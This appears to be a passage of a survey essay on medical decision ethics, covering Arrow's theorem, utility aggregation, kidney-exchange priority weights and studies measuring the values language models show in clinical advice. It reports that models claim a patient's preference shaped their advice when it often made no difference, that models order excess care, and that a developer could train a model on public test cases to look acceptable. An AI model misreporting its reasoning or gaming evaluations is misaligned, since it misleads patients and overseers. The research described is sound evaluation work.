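Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two people. A hospital can still use a method that breaks one of the conditions, but what it gives up depends on which condition the method breaks.

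It could give up the first condition and hope that people's rankings follow a pattern. C, T and F lie on a line from least to most treatment. If each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite, majority voting among three people cannot cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved this, and Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings in Condorcet's paradox do not fit the pattern whatever order the options are placed in. Here the family break the pattern by putting the middle option last. If they ranked the options F, T, C, the trial would beat both alternatives. But their actual ranking is reasonable, and a hospital cannot tell them to change it to make the vote work.

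The fifth condition fails if the group scores options by giving two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. In the example, every option gets three points. If the clinician comes to prefer F to T but still puts C last, F has four points and C has three, although nobody has changed how they rank F against C. With a points system, a developer can therefore affect the choice between two treatments by changing which other options the software lists.

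Dropping the second condition means accepting cycles and settling them another way, such as by holding votes in a fixed order. The third condition is hard to give up because few people would defend a method that overrode a unanimous preference. In medicine, the strongest case is for dropping the fourth, because when a decision affects only one patient, her preferences should usually settle it.

### Adding utilities

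Arrow also assumed that the method receives only rankings. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he saw no use for information about how strongly people felt. Someone who rejects that assumption can add up utilities, and the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing so.

Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out Harsanyi's theorem for choices between gambles, which are options with known probabilities of each outcome. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of the gambles follows the rules of expected utility, and that the overall ranking does too. It also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then match a sum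 of the individuals' expected utilities, provided the analyst chooses the scale for each person's utility appropriately.

That last proviso matters in medicine because a person's choices between gambles fix her utilities only up to a zero point and a scale. Setting death at 0 and full health at 1 is a convention, and adding the resulting utilities assumes that the difference between death and full health matters equally for each person. In the unit where half the patients have a *u* of 0.95, the best single policy would change from gentler to intensive if those patients' utilities counted about 1.9 times as much as the other group's. Someone might argue for unequal weights because one group is younger and has more years to lose. Neither the theorem nor a more accurate measurement of *u* can settle that argument.

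Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Fear of dying, for instance, can inflate a patient's answer in the standard gamble. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about words. Even if she is right about the philosophy, a hospital still has to choose between the time trade-off and the standard gamble, which can lead to different treatments.

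The condition about agreement is also questionable, because people can agree on a treatment only because one of them has the facts wrong. Suppose two relatives both favour the gentler sepsis treatment. The first puts *u* at 0.7 and has the facts right. The second puts *u* at 1 but wrongly believes that only 55% of patients survive the intensive treatment. With the correct figure of 62%, the second would gain 0.04 from switching to the intensive treatment and the first would lose 0.018, so the sum favours the treatment that both of them reject. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes but not over matters of fact. A doctor should therefore correct the mistake before counting anyone's preference.

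### Decisions about one patient

No vote or sum can override a capable patient's refusal. If she understands her situation and chooses comfort care, the doctors may not impose a trial just because two others prefer it. The cycle in the example then disappears, because C was the patient's first choice. Yu and colleagues raise the same autonomy concern about software that applies a group's utilities to an individual.

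A patient's right to refuse treatment does not entitle her to any treatment she wants. Even if she ranks full treatment first, she cannot oblige a doctor to give her a drug that would not work or to move another patient out of a bed. In Arrow's terms, she is a dictator only over the treatments that doctors can reasonably offer her.

The others still contribute to the decision. The clinician knows which options are feasible and how likely each outcome is. If the patient cannot speak, relatives can report what she would have wanted, though they are often wrong. The family's ranking in the example, F, C, T, could be their estimate of the patient's wishes, which is evidence about her preferences, or what they want for themselves, which should carry little weight against hers. Counting the ranking as a separate vote confuses the two.

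Hospitals and payers have legitimate concerns about beds and budgets, but they should state them as limits on what is available. Suppose patients' average *u* is 0.85 and a hospital quietly sets its default at 0.75 to shorten stays. The software would then recommend the gentler treatment instead of the intensive one, and families would think it was based on what was best for the patient. They could challenge an announced limit on beds, but they would not know about the lowered default.

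### Decisions about scarce resources

When two patients need the same bed, the hospital needs some way to compare them. Suppose these are the expected utilities:

| Who gets the bed | First patient | Second patient | Average | Worse-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| Second patient | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Giving the bed to the first patient produces the higher average. Giving it to the second leaves the worse-off patient in a better position. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper on making AI systems serve people with different values, describe a family of formulas that covers both approaches:

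*W* = (average of *uᵢ*<sup>1−*α*</sup>)<sup>1/(1−*α*)</sup>

Here *uᵢ* is each person's utility and *α* sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. The formula gives the ordinary average at *α* = 0 and the geometric mean at *α* = 1. As *α* grows, the lowest utility counts for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person's utility counts. In the bed example, the answer changes at a value of *α* between 0.6 and 0.7. No medical fact determines *α*, so the people who run the unit have to choose and defend it. They also have to assume that the two patients' utilities are comparable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that reported values may not be.

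Even then, a formula of this kind can leave out whether the choice is made fairly. If both patients would gain equally from the bed, adding utilities gives the same total whether one of them simply gets it or a coin toss decides. Many people would think the coin toss fairer because it gives both a chance. Peter Diamond, whom Greaves cites, made a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

### Public judgements in a kidney exchange

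Researchers have tried to build the public's views into a rule for allocating kidneys. A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type. Two patients can swap donors, or more can take part in a longer loop or chain. Because the number of possible combinations is huge, several countries use algorithms to find the best set of swaps.

Two sets of kidney swaps often allow the same number of transplants. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not both, so one of those two must miss out. A standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to break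 such ties.

The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which patient characteristics should and should not affect priority. Age was mentioned 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. Health related to behaviour, such as diet and drinking, was mentioned 53 times for and 5 against, and general health 44 times for and 9 against. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its total.

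The researchers then described eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get the kidney. They chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons. They chose the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in only 6.4%.

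A Bradley-Terry model, the method that Tan and colleagues used to compare courses of sepsis, turned the 8,092 answers into scores. In this version, a patient's chance of being chosen from a pair is that patient's score divided by the pair's total. The most popular patient scored 1 and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the first 81% of the time. The least popular patient scored 0.003.

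The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score. It never reduces the number of transplants to favor a higher-scoring patient, because the survey respondents were not asked about that trade-off.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times for each algorithm. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched every type of patient at about the same rate, while the adapted one matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all the difference was among pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Age and drinking made little difference for other pairs.

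### What the weights leave out

The scores measure how predictably people chose between patients, not how much each patient matters. If 90% of people prefer one patient to another, the first patient's score will be nine times as high, whether those people felt strongly or could hardly decide. Freedman and colleagues make this point and tested whether it mattered. They replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the matches barely changed. This is reassuring when the scores are used to break ties, but it would not be if a hospital used them to weigh one high-scoring patient against two low-scoring ones.

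The survey also does not establish whether the public's preferences are fair. Participants may have given heavy drinkers lower priority because they expected the transplants to fail or because they blamed the drinkers for their illness, and their choices do not show which. The participants were not a representative sample and had no expert advice on how cancer in remission affects survival. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange and said that patients, donors and surgeons should have a say.

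A single set of weights also hides disagreement. Most people preferred the 30-year-old who rarely drank, but some did not, and their views had no effect on the final order. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same answers to estimate how preferences vary across the population. Each time a new pair entered the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a new set of weights from that range and used it to rank possible recipients of that donor's kidney.

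Freedman judged the methods by how recipients were ranked, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median of the average rank was 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with fixed weights and 4.06 with no priorities. The comparison is biased towards the new method, which was designed to satisfy the same rankings used to judge it. A better argument for the method is that it sometimes gives low-ranked patients priority. But a random draw may then give two patients in the same circumstances different results, and a hospital would have to explain this to the one who lost.

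Weights of either kind may also be too simple. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about similar choices. Ten gave a characteristic more weight in some ranges than in others, for example by ignoring it until it passed a certain level. Six were unsure of some judgements, and four changed their opinions during the interview, which is consistent with Boerstler and colleagues' finding that answers were unstable across repeated sessions. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

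### Alternatives to a single answer

Many decisions do not need one set of values for everybody. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways an AI system can reflect diverse values, which they call Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

An Overton-pluralistic system presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In the sepsis example, the software would describe both treatments and explain which values favour each. This suits a conversation with a patient who has time to think, or with relatives who have not yet worked out what she would want. It is also useful because clinicians often disagree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presented 25 physicians with 50 ethical dilemmas, and in 24 of them neither option won more than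 70% of the votes. If a patient hears only one recommendation, it may depend on which clinician is on duty.

It is hard to decide which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers with suggestive evidence and answers that many people would agree with, subject to further restrictions such as safety. Popularity alone is a poor test in medicine, since many people believe that antibiotics cure colds. Listing weak options beside strong ones can also make them seem equally well supported. Engineers are making systems that present several answers easier to build. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give several perspectives, where an earlier method combined several models. But a doctor with minutes to act may not have time to read several perspectives.

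A steerable system, which adapts its answer to a stated set of values, best suits a decision about one patient whose preferences are known. A doctor could enter a *u* of 0.95 and get advice based on it. The patients in the averaging example would each get the better treatment. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad groups can produce stereotypes, so the doctor should enter the patient's stated preferences rather than the patient's age or religion.

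Institutions can also steer a system towards their own values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) argues that training on pooled human preferences may build in a general consensus instead of an organisation's values, and so recommends steering. It also reports that, in one of the areas tested, models had similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's decision process. A hospital that checked only the final recommendations could therefore miss that its software was applying the wrong values. When the hospital's instructions conflict with a patient's preferences about her own treatment, her preferences should take priority, within limits the hospital has announced.

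A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 55% of a population favours one treatment, the system recommends it 55% of the time. Such a system suits research and planning, for instance when a hospital wants a rough idea of how the public might respond to a proposed rule before it runs a real survey. Developers would have to test whether the system's answers match the population's, because Sorensen and colleagues found that training models from 2024 or earlier to be helpful and safe usually moved their answers further from those of real populations.

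Matching recommendations to the spread of opinion in a unit is a bad way to advise individual patients. In the unit where half the patients have a *u* of 0.95, the system would recommend each treatment half the time regardless of who was asking, so its recommendations would be wrong for half the patients. The average expected utility would be 0.541, lower than if everyone received the gentler treatment.

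*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that all three forms take too little account of how people's social roles and power affect the values they express, and that a system should not act on every preference. The intensive-care example supports this, because an insurer's wish to save money is a real preference but does not belong among reasonable views about what is good for the patient.

None of the three forms can allocate the last bed. Listing the reasonable answers leaves the bed unassigned, and a system that adapted to each patient in turn could assign it to both. Random recommendations would give both patients a chance, but their odds would depend on how popular they were. The unit needs one rule for everyone, and should publish it before knowing which patients will need the bed. Surveys such as the kidney study can inform that rule if the people who adopt it check whether the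 public's preferences reflect prejudice and explain the weights they choose.

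## The values language models show in clinical recommendations

Researchers give language models clinical cases and infer from the recommendations how much weight the models give to different values. They do this because a language model has no explicit list of such weights, unlike the kidney-exchange algorithm of Freedman and colleagues, whose weights could be published and disputed. A model's description of its own values may also not match its advice.

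### Turning choices into weights

The most detailed attempt to measure these values is ValuePrism, in which Chandak and colleagues gave 50 dilemmas to 12 language models and 25 American physicians. Each dilemma describes a patient and offers two medically reasonable options that favour different values. One patient is a baby born at 25 weeks who is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive with severe disability. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment, while several clinicians worry that treatment places a disproportionate burden on her. The options are to continue intensive care or to take her off the ventilator that day and keep her comfortable.

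GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted the dilemmas from cases in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the answer depended on clinical evidence rather than values, or because the situation was contrived. They edited nearly half of the 50 they kept.

Each option has a tag for each of the four principles of medical ethics. The tag is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. In a psychiatric case, for example, holding a patient in hospital against her will promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. The researchers subtract the second option's tags from the first's to get a difference, *Δ*, for each principle. They then fit a formula much like the one for discrete choice experiments:

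log(odds of choosing the first option) = *w*<sub>A</sub>*Δ*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*Δ*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>*Δ*<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>*Δ*<sub>J</sub>

The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. A large *w* means the decision-maker tends to choose whichever option does better on that principle. Neither the models nor the physicians saw the tags.

To compare decision-makers, the researchers convert the four weights into shares that add up to 100%:

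Share of principle *v* = exp(*w*<sub>v</sub>/0.262) / (sum of the same expression over all four principles)

They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known weights of 500 simulated decision-makers.

These shares look more extreme than the choices behind them. GPT-5.2 has a share of 6.1% for autonomy and 67.6% for beneficence, while the physicians as a group have 43.7% and 28.6%. Suppose a patient with sepsis dreads long intensive treatment, so that a gentler treatment promotes autonomy and the intensive one promotes beneficence, and all the other tags are 0. The log odds of choosing the gentler treatment are *w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>, which equals 0.262 times the logarithm of the ratio of the autonomy share to the beneficence share. This is 0.11 for the physicians, or a probability of 53%, and −0.63 for GPT-5.2, or 35%. So although GPT-5.2's beneficence share is eleven times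 its autonomy share, it would be expected to choose the intensive treatment in about two out of three such cases.

### Consistent models and divided physicians

The physicians often disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people, was only 0.244. Each model answered every case ten times, and the median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

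The researchers asked each model ten times but each physician only once. The results show that physicians disagreed with one another, but they do not show that a model is more consistent than a single physician. A physician asked repeatedly might also give the same answer most of the time, as people in the kidney studies did even on hard pairs.

The difference matters when many patients receive advice from the same source. If physicians split 60 to 40 on a dilemma, patients who see different physicians will hear both recommendations, but if all those physicians pass on one model's advice, nearly every patient will hear the same one. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture. Disagreement among physicians helps patients mainly because a patient whose physician doesn't share their values can ask someone else.

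Asking a second model may be less useful than asking a second doctor. Any two models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, compared with 38% to 82% for any two physicians. The researchers found no significant difference between models and physicians in how varied their value profiles were, so they had no evidence that the models had converged on one set of values. But two models with different profiles can still give a patient the same recommendation.

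The researchers also tested ten of the models without the original requirement to choose, and about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options. However, the cases discourage other answers. The description of the premature baby, for example, rules out a time-limited trial and a transfer to another hospital as not feasible. On a real ward, a doctor might find a third option by spending an hour with the parents or calling a colleague. ValuePrism measures what people and models choose when no such option is available.

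### How close the models are to physicians

The table gives every profile and orders the models by distance (Jensen–Shannon divergence) from the physicians' pooled profile. This distance is 0 for identical profiles and at most 1.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – |
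| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22.1% | 32.7% | 21.1% | 24.1% | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 25.6% | 0.094 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 39.7% | 0.095 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1% | 51.9% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 0.108 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1% | 66.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
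| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |

Individual physicians also differ from the pooled profile, and 95% of their distances were below 0.147. Eight of the 12 models were also below 0.147, so Chandak and colleagues conclude that most models fall within the physicians' range. Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro were only slightly above it.

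A model can count as within the range and still give autonomy a smaller share than any single physician did, because the distance combines all four principles. Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6 are examples. Every model gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six, including these two, were below 16.7%, the lowest share for any single physician. A hospital worried about software that overrides patients' wishes would learn more from the autonomy column than from the overall distance.

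The physicians' range is also wide partly because the measurements are noisy. Each physician's profile comes from 50 single answers, and for 14 of the 25 physicians the researchers could not rule out equal weights on all four principles. A second method reduces the noise by pulling the profiles towards the group average, which narrows the range. Under this method, the same four models each had a probability above 97% of being outside the range, and four more, including Claude Opus 4.5, had a probability above 85%. The number of models that resemble physicians therefore depends on how the analysis treats uncertainty about the physicians.

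The tags are another weak point. Eight physicians who had helped to build the set of cases tagged them again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed on only 59% of tags on average. Most disagreements were over whether an option affected a principle at all, and only 17% were over whether it promoted or violated the principle. When the researchers recalculated the profiles using the new tags, the top principle stayed the same for just six of the 12 models. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. We can therefore be fairly confident that Gemini 3 Pro's choices were closer to this panel's than GPT-5.2's were, but less confident that avoiding harm is Claude Opus 4.5's top principle.

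The panel was small and unrepresentative. The 25 physicians volunteered about an hour of their time, and the researchers recruited them mainly through American academic medical centres. Doctors elsewhere may give more weight to families or public resources.

The researchers tested the 12 models in January 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of them. In July they repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Its autonomy share was 12.0%, about twice that of GPT-5.2, and the justice share fell from 14.2% to 5.9%. Beneficence still had the largest share, at 68.7%. Its distance from the physicians was 0.141, just inside the cut-off, and the majority recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases.

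### When the patient states a preference

A default profile matters less if the model changes its advice when given the patient's preferences. Chandak and colleagues tested this indirectly with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rewording a case changed the recommendation in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when they ran the same text again. When they reversed the details that carried values, such as which treatment the patient preferred, the recommendation changed in 23% of trials.

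The researchers read this as a sign that the models respond to values rather than wording. But the recommendation stayed the same in 77% of trials. That may often be reasonable, because a reversed detail might concern fairness to other patients, and the rest of the case still matters. A capable patient's own wish about her treatment, though, should usually change the advice, and the 77% average does not separate these situations.

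In a pilot study, *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how four language models respond to patients' stated preferences. He took two cases from the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. To each case he added a sentence in which the patient stated a preference, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, or the opposite. Each case had 12 versions with different preferences and one with none, and each model answered every version once, for 104 trials.

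The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu's sensitivity index is the size of the change in rating from the no-preference version, divided by 4, the largest possible change on the scale. A move from 3 to 2 scores 0.25. For eight of the statements, he specified in advance which way the rating should move.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Mean sensitivity | Moved in the expected direction |
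|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

The mean changes ranged from about half a point to just over one point on the five-point scale. Basu's text also describes them as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but half a point is about 13% of the largest possible change, four points, which is consistent with the index.

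A model can score low without ignoring the patient. Claude and Gemini started at 2.0, so their ratings could fall by only one point for a patient who wanted less treatment, which gives a score of 0.25. Some preferences also should not change the advice. In the sepsis example, a patient who raises her *u* from 0.85 to 0.95 should get the same treatment. It is more worrying that Gemini's rating failed to move as expected for more than a third of the statements that had a predicted direction.

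All four models acknowledged the patient's values whenever she stated any, and they nearly always reported that those values had influenced the recommendation. A doctor who reads "given your preference for quality of life" in the advice therefore learns almost nothing about whether the preference made a difference. The ValuePrism explanations have a similar weakness. On average, the models mentioned 86% of the principles relevant to a case, counting both sides equally, yet they nearly always reached the same conclusion. Removing or reversing the patient's statement and asking again is a simple way to check whether it affected the recommendation.

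Basu also tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and one case. Asking the model to score each treatment on several criteria and asking it to disclose its default values first each raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four of the eight statements to five. The model's sensitivity fell slightly when it had to list the patient's values before reasoning. None of the differences was statistically significant.

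Two cases are too few to rank the models, and nobody checked the models' ratings of their own advice against a clinician's judgement. The pilot is more useful for distinguishing resemblance to physicians from responsiveness to patients. Gemini 3 Pro was closest to the physicians in ValuePrism but changed least in response to patients' stated preferences in Basu's study. If larger studies find the same, a hospital that chose a model because it resembles doctors could get one that adapts poorly to individual patients.

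### One risk against another

The four principles are broad, and a model can agree with experts overall while weighing two particular harms differently. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) studied this in type 1 diabetes. People with the condition often wear a sensor that records their glucose throughout the day. Low glucose can make a person confused or unconscious within minutes, while high glucose mostly does its damage over years, so judging how well someone is doing means weighing the two dangers against each other.

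In one study, researchers created artificial glucose records and asked five commercial language models which of two patients had better control. They turned the answers into a ranking and compared it with two standard measures, time in range and the Glycemia Risk Index. Time in range is the share of time a patient's glucose is within target limits. The index weights low and high readings differently, based on clinicians' judgements of how much each matters. Newer models' rankings matched the index more closely than older models' did, but some models still weighed mildly low and mildly high glucose differently from the clinicians.

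An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose clinicians treat an hour of mildly low glucose as three times as bad as an hour of mildly high glucose, while a model weights them equally. One patient has one low hour and four high hours a day, and another has two of each. Lower scores are better. The clinicians' scores are 7 and 8, so they think the first patient is doing better. The model's scores are 5 and 4, so it ranks the second patient as better off. If most pairs in the test differ much more than this, the two rankings will match on nearly all of them and the correlation will be high. The rankings differ only when one patient has more of one risk and less of the other, which is also the trade-off a doctor faces when deciding whether to raise the insulin dose.

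The same problem could go unnoticed in sepsis software. A model's doses might match doctors' choices 95% of the time because most doses are easy to choose, but still differ whenever more fluid would help the kidneys and strain the lungs. Testers should include pairs of cases in which one harm rises as the other falls.

### What expensive care plans reveal

Several studies have found that language models recommend more care than doctors do. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in NEJM AI, led by Dvir Aran, that measured the difference in cost. The researchers gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real visits to clinics and emergency departments and asked for a treatment plan for each visit. They priced these plans and the treating physicians' plans at 2026 Medicare rates.

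The 20 general-purpose models recommended care costing $314 a visit on average, compared with $97 for the physicians. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*, the average for individual systems ranged from $209 to $599. Diagnostic tests cost $176 a visit for the models and $71 for the physicians, a difference that accounts for nearly half of the gap. Extra referrals to specialists made up most of the rest. Physicians had ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits, and the models added tests to between 45% and 79% of those, often routine blood panels. Systems built for medicine did not recommend less care than the general-purpose models.

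A test order, like a dose in the sepsis records, can reflect an estimate as well as a value, so the extra tests don't by themselves show that the models put more weight on catching disease or less on money. Suppose a doctor and a model would both order a thyroid test if the chance of disease were above 3%. The doctor has examined the patient and puts the chance at 1%. The model has only the notes and puts it at 5%, so it orders the test even though its values are the same as the doctor's. Now suppose that both put the chance at 2%, but the doctor's threshold is still 3% and the model's is 1%. The model again orders a test that the doctor wouldn't, this time because their values differ. Researchers could tell these cases apart by first asking both for their probability estimates.

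When the researchers prompted the systems to be cost-conscious, or even extremely unwilling to spend money, the plans became cheaper but still cost more than the physicians'. So part of the gap depended on how much weight the model gave to cost. The rest could be due to missing information, a low threshold that the instruction did not raise enough, or a tendency to write long lists when asked for a plan. Physicians may also have ordered tests that they did not mention in their notes, which would make their plans look cheaper than they were.

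Not all the extra care was wasteful. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The researchers compare the general pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to avoid being sued. Nobody can sue a language model, so the comparison applies only to what the models order, not why. Still, a model that learned from the records of defensive doctors might well produce defensive plans.

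Earlier research found a similar pattern. UCSF's *When it comes to emergency care, ChatGPT overprescribes* (2024) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read emergency doctors' notes and decided whether patients needed hospital admission, X-rays or other scans, or antibiotics, with 1,000 visits for each decision. Both models tended to recommend each more often than necessary, and GPT-4 was 8% less accurate than resident physicians. Both models are now old. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted replies to patients' messages. The drafts tended to go straight to a diagnosis or a treatment, whereas clinicians would first ask when the pain started or how bad it was, and asking such questions often makes a test unnecessary.

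However, recommending more care does not necessarily make patients safer. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the models' severely harmful mistakes in another study. A plan that includes an unnecessary cholesterol test but leaves out a scan the patient needs could harm her, even though its total cost would suggest a cautious model.

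### The Human Values Project

ValuePrism compares models with doctors from one country. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote both ValuePrism and the glucose study, leads the broader Human Values Project. It aims to test language models in settings ranging from rural India to cities in China and the United States, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). The project would record how closely a model's decisions match those of each community and whether developers can adjust the model to fit local clinical values.

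The case for doing this is that a default which suits Boston may be wrong for a village clinic a day's journey from the nearest scanner. But a community's decisions do not all reflect its values. Doctors in a poor district may rarely recommend intensive care because they think patients there would not want it, or because they have no beds. A model that copied their decisions would keep recommending less care even after the district opened an intensive care unit. The project would need to record what doctors and patients do, and also ask them what they would choose if resources were available.

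Local adjustment also leaves open whose values the model should follow within a community. Kohane raised this question in a panel for the American Medical Informatics Association. The panel's abstract, *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, notes that a model's utilities may come from patients, providers or third parties. Patients generally assume that their doctor is trying to maximise the patient's utility, but they might not assume this of software if they knew that an insurer had set its instructions.

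### Labels for the values in a model

Some tools may put saving money first, while others may favour patient autonomy or aggressive treatment, and a doctor cannot tell which from the recommendation alone. One response is to label systems with their default values, as "The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI", a paper in NEJM AI, proposes. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Kohane led the work as part of a project called Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare.

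The proposed "Values In the Model" label resembles the nutrition label on food. As Basu describes it, the label would separate allocative values, which concern how the system distributes resources and what business model it serves, from individual-care values, which concern patients' preferences, tolerance of risk and the weight given to quality of life. This separation is useful because, if a hospital had lowered its sepsis software's default *u* to free up beds, an accurate label would list that under allocative values.

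The individual-care part is harder to write, because knowing that a model gives autonomy a 6.1% share doesn't help a doctor much. It would help her more to know when the advice changes. For the two sepsis treatments, a tester could give the software the survival and disability percentages, vary only the patient's stated *u*, and record where the recommendation switches. It should switch at 0.79. If it switches at 0.4, the software recommends the intensive treatment to every patient with a *u* between 0.4 and 0.79, who would be better off with the gentler one by their own values. If the label gave the switch point, the doctor would know which patients' recommendations to double-check. Because the tester supplies the percentages, the software's own estimates of survival should not affect the result, as long as it uses the figures it receives.

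The project's consensus statement concluded that no existing organisation combines the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to test models. Developers know their models best but have an interest in a flattering label. An independent body would be more credible, but it would need to keep some of its test cases secret. The 50 ValuePrism cases are public, so a developer could train a model to give acceptable answers to them without changing its advice in other cases.

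A label made in good faith could still mislead. GPT-5.2 rated its own advice 4.0 for aggressiveness in Basu's heart case and 3.0 in his cancer case, so a single average of 3.5 would describe neither. Two cases cannot establish a difference between specialties, but Basu is probably right that labels should cover one clinical area at a time. Labels also go out of date. A label for GPT-5.2 would have shown more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's justice share. The top principle also changed for half of the ValuePrism models when other physicians supplied the tags, so a label naming a model's "main value" would imply more certainty than the method can give.

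A label for the model alone would also leave out whatever the hospital or vendor adds to it. GPT-4's advice on growth hormone depended on whose side it was prompted to take, and an instruction to save money made the care plans in the NEJM AI study cheaper. The tester therefore has to examine the system as the hospital has set it up, including its standing instructions, and test it again whenever the model or those instructions change. Few hospitals have staff who could write suitable test cases, but many could run cases prepared by an outside body and send back the answers for scoring.

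## Dividing the decision between clinician and machine

A hospital that knows which values its software favours still has to decide how clinicians will work with it. Wilson and colleagues list eight ways in which these arrangements can differ, including who controls the decision, when the clinician and the software each contribute, and how much information they share. The arrangement also affects whose values shape the first answer and whether anyone else can correct them.

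### Machine first or clinician first

When the machine advises first, the software reads the record and displays a recommendation, which the clinician accepts, changes or rejects. Whoever built or configured the software has set the values, and the clinician can correct them only if she notices them. If sepsis software maximises survival and recommends the intensive treatment, the screen does not show that this patient would put *u* at 0.5.

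In the clinician-first order, the clinician records her judgement, then sees the machine's advice and decides whether to change her answer. Her values shape the first answer, and she can consult the patient before the software suggests anything. The hospital has a record of both answers, so an auditor can see when the advice changed a decision. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this order "Hound" and the machine-first order "Ram".

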